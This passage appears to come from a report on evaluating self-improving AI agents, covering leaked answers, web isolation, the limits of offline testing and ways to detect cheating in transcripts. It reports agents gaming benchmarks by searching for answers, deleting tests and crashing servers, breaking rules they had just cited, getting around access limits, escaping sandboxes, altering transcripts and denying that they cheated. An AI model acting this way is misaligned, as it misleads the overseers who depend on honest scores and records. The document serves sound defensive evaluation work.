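All four corrections are under one point, so leaks explain very little of these scores. Across the two models, the teams solved 13 of 22 flagged problems without the leaked pages. An agent with a flagged pass might therefore have solved the problem anyway, so rerunning the case is better than marking it wrong. But only leaks that someone notices can be rerun, and Anthropic's first check missed some in both models.

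In some tests, agents find no leaked answers. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system in which one agent searches the web for background before the system writes a program that simulates an environment. A check of everything this agent retrieved in 50 cases from two benchmarks found no ten-word sequence that also appeared in the correct programs. This suggests the system wasn't copying outright, though exact matching would miss the same solution written differently. The result is also consistent with the findings of Han and colleagues, because if 3% of cases leaked, a sample of 50 would contain none about 22% of the time.

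### Telling agents not to look

Leaving the network on and telling the agent not to search for answers would be much simpler. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested this approach on 22 models from seven providers. The tasks were 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. People had already solved these puzzles in public competitions, and the agents had web search tools.

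The researchers gave each model every puzzle once under each of three prompts. The first did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not look up the solution. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The researchers used a language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers to audit all 1,518 runs. They excluded 23 runs from the results because one model had mostly stopped without attempting the puzzles.

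| Instruction | Runs with a cheating attempt | Passes that involved cheating | Pass rate | Pass rate without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Instructions clearly reduced cheating and are easy to add, but eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe instruction. In seven runs under that instruction, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

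"Cheating" is a debatable word for the runs in which nobody had told the models not to look for solutions. The models had search tools, and many may simply have used them. This matters for judging a model's character but not its score, because a copied solution is poor evidence of skill either way.

The 37.1% figure also depends on a broad definition of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the puzzle or the competition, even if it found no solution. An earlier audit of Cybench, which counted confirmed cases, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). Part of the gap may also arise because other evaluators include instructions against cheating by default.

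Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated some scores by up to five times, which seems too high. That figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten puzzles without an instruction but only two of them cleanly. With the standard instruction it solved nine cleanly, so it could evidently score nearly as well without cheating. Across all the models, the clean pass rate rose from 26.1% to 34.4% under the severe instruction. If that is closer to their real ability, cheating added about 7 points to the baseline score of 41.5%, not 15. The BrowseComp reruns also suggest that such estimates of inflation are too high.

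Results for individual models are less reliable because each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition. The researchers estimate that chance alone can make two runs of the same model differ by about 4 of the 23 puzzles. A few models cheated slightly more with an instruction than without one, but those increases are within this range.

Another weakness of an instruction is that a self-improving agent may be able to edit it. Models passed 41.5% of the puzzles with no instruction and 36.6% with the severe one, so a promotion rule based only on passes would tend to favour a candidate whose prompt had lost the severe instruction. The evaluator should add such instructions at the start of every run, outside the part of the prompt that the proposer can change.

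Instructions also changed where models cheated. Runs in which a model searched the web for answers fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which it searched its own sandbox for them rose from 15 to 20. The increase is small, but seven models that had never searched the sandbox for answers began to do so under the severe instruction. Evaluators who cut off the web should expect some agents to search the sandbox files more, and should make sure those files contain no answers.

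### Changing pages, real damage and outward leaks

Live pages make comparisons unreliable even when no answers are online. Suppose the refund agent could check a courier's website to see when a parcel arrived. The shop tests the incumbent on Monday, the courier redesigns its site on Tuesday, and the candidate fails several cases on Wednesday because it can't find the delivery date. The sign test assumes that both versions faced the same cases, but the redesign changed them. Running the two versions side by side reduces the problem, but then the shop can't reuse the incumbent's stored score. It also doesn't help someone who repeats the test a month later to check a suspicious result.

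In 2026, AI models, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, reached outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left some of the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs for which the testers had deliberately enabled internet access.

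In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, Anthropic responded by making isolation the default for cybersecurity tests, with exceptions for tests that need the web. On 9 October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further, less serious cases from other evaluations and from internal use, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that these had minimal real-world impact but still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cutoff covers all of those evaluations and will last until Anthropic can be sure of controlling its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

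The October cases are more relevant to an ordinary self-improving agent than the break-ins, because they did not all come from tests of hacking. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. A self-improvement loop can select for this trait, because if working around a restriction sometimes turns a failure into a pass, candidates that do it more often will score higher.

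A loop also produces many runs. Testing 80 candidates on the refund shop's 180 public cases takes 14,400 runs. If the agent took a harmful action on a real system in 1 run in 10,000, there would be a 76% chance of at least one harmful action. Few teams would accept that risk to evaluate candidates they will mostly throw away.

An agent with network access can also leak the hidden cases. If it searches for a phrase from a case, it sends that phrase to the search company, and if it asks for help on a forum, it may publish the phrase. For the refund shop, the phrase may contain a customer's name or order number. Each search also makes a benchmark case slightly more likely to end up in a future model's training data. Han and colleagues warn that small leaks, repeated over millions of queries, can shorten the useful life of a test. A live connection also lets an agent leave notes for its next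 run on an outside service, where resetting the sandbox won't remove them.

### Agents whose model runs elsewhere

Most agents can't be fully offline, because their language model runs on the servers of the company that sells it. Anthropic's August guidance allows for this. The test environment should have only one outside connection, to the model's API, and its access keys should stay outside the environment. The evaluator should check this setup before every evaluation.

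Everything the model reads passes through that connection. When the refund agent handles a holdout case, the provider receives the customer's message, the order record and the text of the policy, but not the label, which stays with the scorer. If the provider kept these inputs for training, a later model might have been trained on every question in the holdout. The shop has to rely on its contract with the provider to rule this out.

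The same connection can also give the model access to the web. Some providers offer a search tool that runs on their own servers, so a model could look something up even though the sandbox has no other outside connection. The shop should route every model call through a small program of its own that rejects any request to turn on such a tool. That program can also record which version of the model answered, in case the provider changes the model between the incumbent's run and the candidate's.

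The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 reflects the same limit. Testing a commercially served model sends the puzzles to another company's servers, so the organiser can no longer be certain that they are secret. To keep a set fully private, the organiser has to reserve it for submitted systems that run on the organiser's own machines. With separate sets, a leak from the commercial tests doesn't spoil the private set. But the two groups of systems are then tested on different puzzles, which may account for a difference of a few points between their scores.

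The refund shop could do something similar by running a model with published weights on its own computers. That would close the last connection, but the test would measure a different agent if the shop's real one uses a commercial model. For a shop with ordinary refund requests, a contract that forbids training on its data is probably enough. A test of dangerous skills, or one that thousands of developers rely on, justifies more caution.

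Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In July, a disclosure by OpenAI about its own models prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. The search found three incidents. Anthropic later discovered that it had missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. A simple precaution is to have a separate program in the sandbox try to reach an outside address before each run, and to cancel the run if it connects.

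Telling a model that it is isolated when it isn't can make matters worse. In those incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now recommends telling a model not to access the internet, rather than telling it that it can't. That instruction remains correct if the barrier fails.

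Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed one through a previously unknown flaw. Evaluators should therefore keep labels out of every place the agent could plausibly reach, even when the network is off.

### What isolation removes

Critics of isolation point out that many agents are meant to use the web. A research agent has to choose search terms, judge which sources to trust, and cope with pages that are missing or out of date. A coding agent looks up the documentation of the libraries it uses. Removing the web changes the distribution of tasks $Q$, so the evaluation measures improvement at a different job. A loop that doesn't let the agent search also can't reward it for searching well, and may promote a candidate that has become worse at it.

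For some agents this objection has no force. The refund agent does its whole job with four tools, and the shop can simulate all of them, so cutting off the web costs it nothing. For a research agent the objection is serious, and the evaluator needs a middle course:

| Arrangement | Published answers | Do pages change between runs? | Harm and outward leaks through the web | Web skills it can test |
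|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web with a block-list | reachable wherever the list has gaps | yes | possible | all |
| Short allow-list | reachable only on permitted sites | yes | possible on permitted sites | reading known sources |
| Frozen snapshot | absent if the copy is early enough or well cleaned | no | none | searching and reading |
| No web | absent | no | none | none |

Block-lists are the weakest of these because the evaluator has to think of every site that might hold an answer, and anyone can publish a new site. Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and still found signs that agents could reach answers elsewhere. Anthropic had to extend its block-list for BrowseComp after its first check missed some leaks.

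An allow-list blocks every site unless someone has approved it. It suits agents that need a few known sources, such as a coding agent that reads the official documentation of three libraries. A documentation site is a better candidate for the list than a forum, because a site where users can post may contain both the answers and a way to send data out. The evaluator should also enforce the list outside the sandbox, because in some of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude got around limits built into its own tool for fetching pages.

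A frozen snapshot is a stored copy of many web pages with a search engine that covers only those pages. Both versions of the agent see the same pages, outsiders can't see their searches, and submitting a form on a copied page has no effect on the real site. A snapshot made before a competition also contains the general literature on the subject but no solutions to that competition's puzzles. This prevents the agent from finding the solutions on the web, but the model may still have seen them in training.

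A candidate may look for a page that the snapshot doesn't contain, which leaves the evaluator with the same problem as an unrecorded tool call. Candidates with new and better search habits may be penalised most. Cleaning a later snapshot also takes judgement. Removing every page that mentions the subject of a question would make the question unanswerable, but leaving the source article in place may make it too easy. A snapshot also can't test whether an agent copes with a page that changes during the task, or knows when not to submit a form.

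Cutting off the web can make some cases impossible to solve. Anthropic advises evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable, noting that agents often look for other ways to complete a task that can't be completed as given. A team that moves an existing test offline should therefore check each case that needed the web, and either supply the missing page or drop the case.

For a research agent, it is probably best to use a snapshot of the web for the many runs that decide promotions and to test only the few surviving versions on the live web. The snapshot limits leaks and damage where there are the most runs and the least tested candidates. The live test can show whether the agent's gains on the snapshot carry over to live pages, but a person or program must be able to stop the agent during it. Anthropic sets a similar condition for outside evaluators who want to test its unreleased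 models online, and works with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model goes beyond its declared task.

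## The case that offline evidence cannot settle deployment

Suppose the refund shop runs its test without web access, keeps the scorer out of the agent's reach, reveals no labels, and has a few thousand fresh holdout cases. A candidate that passes would very probably have handled the shop's past requests better than the incumbent did. The most sceptical researchers agree, but say the shop still doesn't know whether the candidate is safe to release. That can depend on facts that no recording contains, and more recorded cases or better statistics won't supply them.

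### What the recordings leave out

Recordings go out of date. If the shop's payment provider starts rejecting partial refunds in August, the fixtures from March will still accept them, and a candidate that relies on partial refunds will keep passing. The shop can update the fixtures only once it knows about the change. Jiang and colleagues generate new simulated cases whenever Meituan changes its written policies. Every deployed version will eventually have to follow a rule written after its training, but they haven't yet measured how well one does this.

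Customers also react to the agent. Simulated customers can stand in for real ones within a conversation, but they imitate them only roughly. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at the bank Nubank. Real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of conversations, while simulated customers did so in only 22.4%. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that an agent's success rate in *Lost in Simulation* varied by up to 9 points depending on the simulator. Better prompts may not solve these problems. In a small trial in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a prompt based on findings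 about real users made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

Over weeks or months, customers may also change what they ask for. The earlier definition of true performance used one distribution of tasks, $Q$. If the released version influences the requests that arrive, each version $A$ has its own distribution $Q(A)$, and the true improvement of candidate $B$ has two parts:

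$$V(B)-V(A) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(A)}\big[s(B,W)-s(A,W)\big]}_{\text{gain on the old requests}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(B)}[s(B,W)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q(A)}[s(B,W)]}_{\text{effect of the customers' reaction}}.$$

Recordings made while the incumbent was in use can measure how a candidate handles the requests the incumbent received, but not how deploying the candidate would change those requests. Suppose a candidate accepts any claim that an item arrived broken, without asking for a photo. False claims make up 2% of the recorded requests. The candidate gets 76% of the honest requests right and none of the false ones, so it scores 74.5%, compared with 70% for the incumbent. If customers learn that it doesn't ask for photos and false claims rise to 10%, its score falls to 68.4%. A holdout of 80 recorded cases would contain one or two false claims, too few to give any warning.

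An out-of-distribution set can test for such changes only if the people who wrote it thought of them. The shop tests a new currency because it plans to sell abroad. If nobody there expects customers to use their own AI assistants to write complaints, no case will cover that. Even experts studying a fixed set of material miss a lot. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI tools that review proposed code changes, using 50 changes in which experts had listed 136 problems. In 41 instances, at least three independent tools raised the same concern and it was not on the experts' list. Some of these may be false alarms, but each time experts went through the 50 changes again, they found real problems missed in the previous pass.

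Benchmarks can also omit whole kinds of use. For *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with a coding agent. In the longer sessions, people switched between planning, asking questions about the code, reviewing it and reorganising it. Benchmarks built from reported bugs cover a much narrower range of activities.

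### Two worlds with the same record

Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, state the sceptical argument as a theorem. Let $O$ be everything the evaluator can observe before release. A decision rule takes $O$, and perhaps some random numbers, and returns "deploy", "hold" or "abstain". Suppose $O$ has the same probability distribution in two possible worlds, but the candidate is safe and should be deployed in one, and is harmful and should be held back in the other.

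The proof takes a few lines. The rule receives the same inputs in both worlds, so it deploys with the same probability $p$, holds with the same probability $q$, and abstains with the same probability $r$. Deploying is the error in the harmful world, and holding is the error in the safe one. Because $p+q=1-r$, the larger of the two error probabilities is at least half of $1-r$:

$$\max\{\Pr\nolimits_{\text{harmful}}(\text{deploy}),\ \Pr\nolimits_{\text{safe}}(\text{hold})\} = \max(p,q) \ \ge\ \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

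A rule that abstains 20% of the time therefore errs at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds. Behera and Payal note that this argument is standard in statistics. It is also the extreme case of Guo and colleagues' bound, where good and bad candidates produce exactly the same evidence.

Their example is a hospital that tests a rule for giving on-call clinicians temporary permission to export records. The stored requests show no violations, which is consistent with two possible worlds. In the safe world, every permission expires before the next shift. In the harmful world, a separate program renews some of the permissions, and a later change sends more records from a small group of patients through the sessions with renewed permissions. The record from before deployment includes neither the expiry setting nor the renewal program.

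The theorem's result depends on what the evaluator chose to record. Anyone who had read the renewal program's configuration could have told the two worlds apart. A team that suspects a particular hidden difference can therefore look for it.

The 40% is also an error rate in the worse of the two worlds, not an average over releases. If 1 in 100 updates with a given evaluation record were harmful, a team that always deployed them would be wrong 1% of the time. That might be acceptable for refunds but not for medical records. The team can't learn this rate from the evaluation record, so it has to rely on experience with earlier releases or knowledge of how the system works.

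OOD cases add to the record $O$, so the theorem also helps explain what their results can show. If the candidate fails the currency cases, the shop has found a real weakness. If it does well on enough of them, the shop can largely rule out the worlds in which the harm comes from mishandling that currency, but every other harmful world remains possible. An OOD score also doesn't estimate performance after release, because nobody knows how often the tested change will occur or what else will change with it.

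### Waiting for fresh outcomes

To illustrate the theorem, Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, one safe and one harmful in each pair. The simulations covered access permissions, scheduling and shared servers, and each went through 50 rounds of updates. All 13,600 public inputs were byte-for-byte identical for the two deployments in each pair, so nine offline decision rules made the same decisions in both.

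This result was guaranteed, because the software that generates the pairs rejects any pair whose public records differ. It confirms that the hidden truth didn't leak into the records, but it doesn't show how often a real update that looks safe offline has a harmful twin, which is what a team deciding on a release would most like to know.

The second half of the study tests a remedy. Once the update is fixed, a monitor collects fresh outcomes, each marked as harmful or not, for every group on a list drawn up in advance. With $G$ groups and $n$ outcomes from a group, it estimates that group's harm rate to within

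$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2Gn(n+1)/\alpha\big)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the total permitted error, here 5%. The factor $n(n+1)$ lets the monitor check after every outcome without exceeding that total. It approves the update if the upper end of every group's range is at or below a limit of 15%, and holds it if the lower end of any range is above the limit. Otherwise it reports that it cannot determine the answer.

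On the 272 pairs, the monitor eventually got every case right:

| Outcomes sought | Safe deployments approved | Harmful deployments held |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 63.2% |
| 2,500 | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 100% |

The monitor did worse in a harder test. Behera and Payal varied how far the harm rate was from the limit (2.5, 5 or 10 points), how common the affected group was (2%, 10% or 50% of cases), and whether the monitor saw all the outcomes or only half. In 14 of these 18 settings, the monitor had not become reliable by 20,000 observations. About 70% of all runs were still undecided at that point, although almost none had ended in a wrong decision. The cautious formula explains part of the indecision, since another method that also allows continuous checking became reliable in 9 settings instead of 4.

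Rare groups cause the longest delays. Suppose the refund shop monitors two groups of customers, and the agent harms 10% of the smaller one, a rate that is below the limit and so counts as safe. Under the formula, the shop needs about 4,200 outcomes from that group before it can expect an approval. If the group makes up 2% of customers, collecting them takes about 210,000 requests. By then the agent will have harmed about 420 people in that group.

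The monitor also relies on the assumptions that each group's harm rate is stable and that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm. But if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may leave without complaining, and harmful outcomes would then be the most likely to go missing.

### How well offline scores have predicted live results

Since the matched pairs are artificial, the best evidence on how much offline tests miss comes from teams that measured the same systems offline and live:

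| Source | Compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alcobaça and colleagues | four versions of a bank's support agent | correlation 0.74 |
| Jiang and colleagues | six versions of a delivery company's support agent | correlation about 0.71, calculated from their published scores |
| Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues | 11 code-review tools | rank correlation 0.69 for precision, −0.05 for F1 |
| Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues | five updates to such tools | same direction in all five |
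| *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* | 113 comparisons between versions of a chat assistant | F1 of 81.1% |

The correlations of about 0.7 are encouraging, but most are based on very few versions. Nubank's simulation correctly ranked the best and worst of four versions but swapped the middle two. A random ordering would do at least that well one time in six. The comparison also used the same automated graders for simulated and real conversations, so it doesn't show that the scores predict customer satisfaction. Nubank's earlier comparison, in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, did measure customer satisfaction, and a version that barely improved offline also barely improved satisfaction.

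At Meituan, the combined offline score rose with every update, from 93.3 to 96.1. Customer satisfaction relative to the old model fell by about 3.5 points after the first update and then rose with each later one. Customers gave few ratings in the early periods, so the fall may be due to chance. Still, judged by the offline score alone, the first update would have looked like a clear success.

The test on Meta's chat assistant is the most careful, because the researchers fixed their prediction method before the live experiments began. The method predicts whether a change will make people use the assistant more or less. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted effects that the live experiment confirmed, with recall, the share of real effects that the method predicted. The 81.1% figure includes comparisons between models of different capability, which were easy to predict because the method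 accounted for that difference.

A self-improving agent usually keeps the same model and changes the prompts or tools around it, so the 78 comparisons between models of similar capability are more relevant. In those comparisons, the method predicted 42 effects. Live experiments confirmed 25 of them and found no clear effect for the other 17. The method missed 8 real effects but never predicted the wrong direction. That is accurate enough to choose which candidates to test live, but not to skip the live test. On another set of comparisons, the method reached an F1 of 72.4%, while the best of five other offline evaluators the company used reached 46.7%. A team therefore can't assume that its own offline score will be as accurate as this method.

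Whether offline and live results agree also depends on what the score measures. For the code-review tools, they agreed on precision, the share of a tool's comments that were useful. They didn't agree on F1, which also counts the problems a tool missed, because developers fix only what matters to them while experts try to list everything. The five updates come closest to what a self-improvement loop has to judge, since in each case the updated tool is compared with its earlier version. But the researchers chose those updates because the live data had already shown a clear jump, so the results provide little evidence about the small gains that most candidates bring.

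Live measures have weaknesses too. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied the 19 days in June 2026 when a US export directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5. Most of its users switched to a model that scored about 11 points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Among 297 developers, access to the stronger model raised the share of code changes merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points, with a 95% range from −1.4 to +4.3. Five model upgrades also brought no clear gain.

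This is weaker evidence against offline scores than it seems, because the developers had already been merging well over 90% of their changes. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, 95% were merged by the same people who wrote them. The merge rate had little room to rise and was a poor measure of quality, so the benchmark gains may have been real without affecting it.

### Rejecting offline and releasing in stages

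Defenders of offline testing can accept the theorem, because it applies only when the safe and harmful worlds produce the same record. Many bad candidates produce a very different one. Jiang and colleagues trained one candidate that handed customers to a human in its first reply. It passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, compared with 95.2% for the version it was built from. Another candidate called tools without stopping and failed on a single trial case. The team rejected both without trying them on customers. The first candidate also shows why one score isn't enough. Its rate of bad cases, 1.88%, was lower than that of any deployed version, because an agent that hands everything over makes few mistakes.

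Offline tests also allow much wider searches. Alcobaça and colleagues tried 29 configurations of their agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes. They chose one configuration and worked further on its prompt. In a live comparison, it raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 8.8 percentage points.

After the offline test, staged release can supply some of the missing evidence. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes four stages, which at the refund shop would work like this:

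| Stage | What the shop learns | What it still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | how the candidate handles recorded requests | anything that has changed since |
| Shadow traffic: the candidate receives copies of live requests while the incumbent answers | how it handles today's requests | how customers respond to it |
| Canary: the candidate serves a small share of customers | how customers and live systems respond | rare cases and slow reactions |
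| Full release, with monitoring | how all customers respond over time | what will change next |

In the shadow stage, the refund tool must still be simulated, or the shop would pay some customers twice. Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which new prompts must pass offline checks and a staged release, and the system can return to the previous version if a safeguard fails.

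A small canary is much better at catching serious faults than at confirming modest gains. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a month and gives 5% of them to the candidate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%, it would need about 1,250 requests for each version, and the candidate would take 25 months to receive that many. Offline, both versions can work through the same cases, which makes small differences easier to detect. A small canary can also fail to show how customers will react to the candidate. Someone who tries a false claim would reach the lenient candidate only one time in twenty, so word that such claims succeed might not spread until the full release.

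Results from live comparisons also become outdated. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when conditions are changing, the comparison itself takes place during the change. Assigning customers to the two versions at random over the same days keeps the comparison fair, but the result still describes only those days.

Going back to the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore adds mandatory checks that no test score can override, such as limits on what the agent's tools may do. Lonkar has not yet tried the full procedure on a real agent, but the refund shop could easily adopt this part of it. The shop could require a person to approve any refund above 50 during the canary and have the payment system allow only one refund per request. The candidate's 50 requests a month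 could then cost the shop at most 2,500 in unapproved refunds, in both the safe world and the harmful one.

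## How a corrupted score is detected and repaired

A cap on refunds limits the damage from a bad promotion, but the shop still has to notice it. Suppose that in round 12 an employee finds the labels of 8 of the 80 holdout cases in a debugging folder that the proposer can read. An agent with a 70% success rate would solve 5.6 of those 8 cases on average, so a candidate that copies all 8 answers gains 2.4 cases, or 3 percentage points. The standard error on 80 cases is 5.1 points, so nobody could spot the leak from the total score. About 27 of the 80 labels would have to leak before the gain reached two standard errors.

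Solving all eight cases doesn't prove that the agent copied the answers either, because an agent with a 70% success rate would do so 5.8% of the time without copying. Yet a leak of this size can change whether a candidate is promoted. A candidate with six wins and no losses fails the first round of REUSE, and two more wins from copied answers are enough to pass it. The shop therefore needs evidence of how the agent got its answers.

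### Reading transcripts

A transcript records everything the agent wrote, each tool call and each response. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading some transcripts manually before automating anything. Successes that took suspiciously few steps are good ones to start with. At the refund shop, that could be a correct refund of 38.50 by an agent that never looked up the item's price.

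The shop can't read thousands of runs by hand, so it needs a scanner, usually a language model told what to flag. Simple word searches miss too much. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they missed refusals that were worded differently. They also recommend checking a sample of the runs that the scanner did not flag. If staff read 60 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the unflagged runs contain any.

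Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, compared their AI judges with two people who had independently labelled 39 runs. The people agreed on the exact label for 31 runs, and the judges matched all 31. This is reassuring, but it is consistent with an error rate of up to 9% even on runs clear enough for two people to agree on.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable than checking its recorded actions. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Reviewers should go by the recorded actions, and the record must be kept where the agent cannot alter it. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) cite a July 2026 incident in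 which models escaped their sandbox and investigators found altered transcripts.

### What CAISI found in its own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, searched its old transcripts for cheating in 2025. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the method. Three language models read each transcript along with a list of known tricks, the run's score and the intended solution. Each gave its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average of at least 5. People then checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI counted:

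| Benchmark | How agents passed without doing the task | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 security puzzles | found answers or walkthroughs online (GPT-5 three times, o3 once) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software bugs | read a newer version of the code (o3 on two tasks) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | removed checks or wrote code just for the tests (o4-mini on five tasks) | 0.2% |
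| CVE-Bench, internal version, 15 known vulnerabilities | crashed the server without using the vulnerability (several models) | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded. All five models on SWE-bench Verified edited test files, but this didn't raise their scores because the scorer restores those files before grading.

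CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends combining AI review with human review and giving the AI reviewers the intended solution. Without the intended solution, the AI reviewers often flagged legitimate solutions to security puzzles. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in its security tests to installing software packages and visiting approved sites. It also advises evaluators to remove leftover answers from the environment, protect the files used in scoring, and add checks hidden from the agent.

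Rules should also be exact. CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. The new rule allows the source code and forbids published exploits. Clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms. Evaluators should publish their settings too. CAISI allowed internet access in its own tests, and only by reading other evaluators' transcripts did it learn that they ran SWE-bench Verified without it.

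CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs when cheating is rare, and having the scorer fail them automatically when it is common. In a promotion decision, discarding runs can inflate a candidate's score. Suppose a candidate solves 56 of 80 cases honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 16. Its score is 78% if the 8 are discarded and 70% if they count as failures. Agents may cheat mostly on cases they would otherwise fail, so the shop should rerun the cases where the candidate cheated, with the shortcut removed, or count them as failures.

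### Why later audits found much more

Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, they found violations on 73% of the tasks for Claude Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures differ from CAISI's partly because CAISI divided by all runs, including failures. Luo and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model in the comparison had passed, and counted a task if any passing attempt on it broke the rules.

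The models also differ. CAISI's logs end with GPT-5 and other models from that period. In the later audit, the rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 4 of 36 tasks for Fable 5.1 and 0 of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that stops copying may fail a task and so drop out of the comparison, but this explains little of the fall, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because access to the web and to the code's history varied between tests.

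The choice of tasks may matter even more. Luo and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on the RE-Bench tasks and 0.7% on the HCAST tasks. One difference is that o3 could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a cheating rate of 57% on three machine-learning tasks in which the researchers had planted shortcuts. That rate is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how often they would cheat on ordinary tasks.

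Studies also define cheating differently. AISI counts attempts, whether or not they worked, as did Dreadnode's audit of Cybench. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs by AISI's measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found shortcuts in 67% of runs on one science benchmark. Its count includes permitted actions, such as submitting a published solution to a task meant to test the agent's own search for one. Definitions can't explain why Luo and colleagues found more cheating than CAISI, because Luo and colleagues required evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut, while CAISI counted any solution that defeated the purpose of the task, whatever the model understood.

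With so many causes, the refund shop can't borrow anyone's rate and has to audit its own runs.

### Canary strings and clean reruns

Transcripts can't show that a model learned the answers in training. One way to check is with canary strings, unique random markers that test makers put in their files. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced them in 2022 so that developers could leave marked pages out of their training data, with mixed results. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that models including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the BIG-bench marker. Google looks for the text of the benchmark questions instead of the marker.

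A model that recites a marker has trained on some page containing it, but that page may have been a blog post about the benchmark. A model may also have seen the questions and still not recite the marker, because anyone who copies them can leave it out. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the method fails if a developer leaks the test on purpose. *AgentFairBench* (2026) puts its own marker on every private case and leaves it off the public cases, so the public cases provide a clean sample for measuring false alarms. But its public code repository also contains the marker, so a model could have learned it there.

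*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests planting canaries in the test environment too, where an honest agent has no reason to look. The refund shop could put a made-up order number next to its labels and raise an alarm if the number appears in a transcript. An agent that copied only the refund amounts would escape this check. A decoy file with wrong amounts would catch it, because the agent would pay out those amounts.

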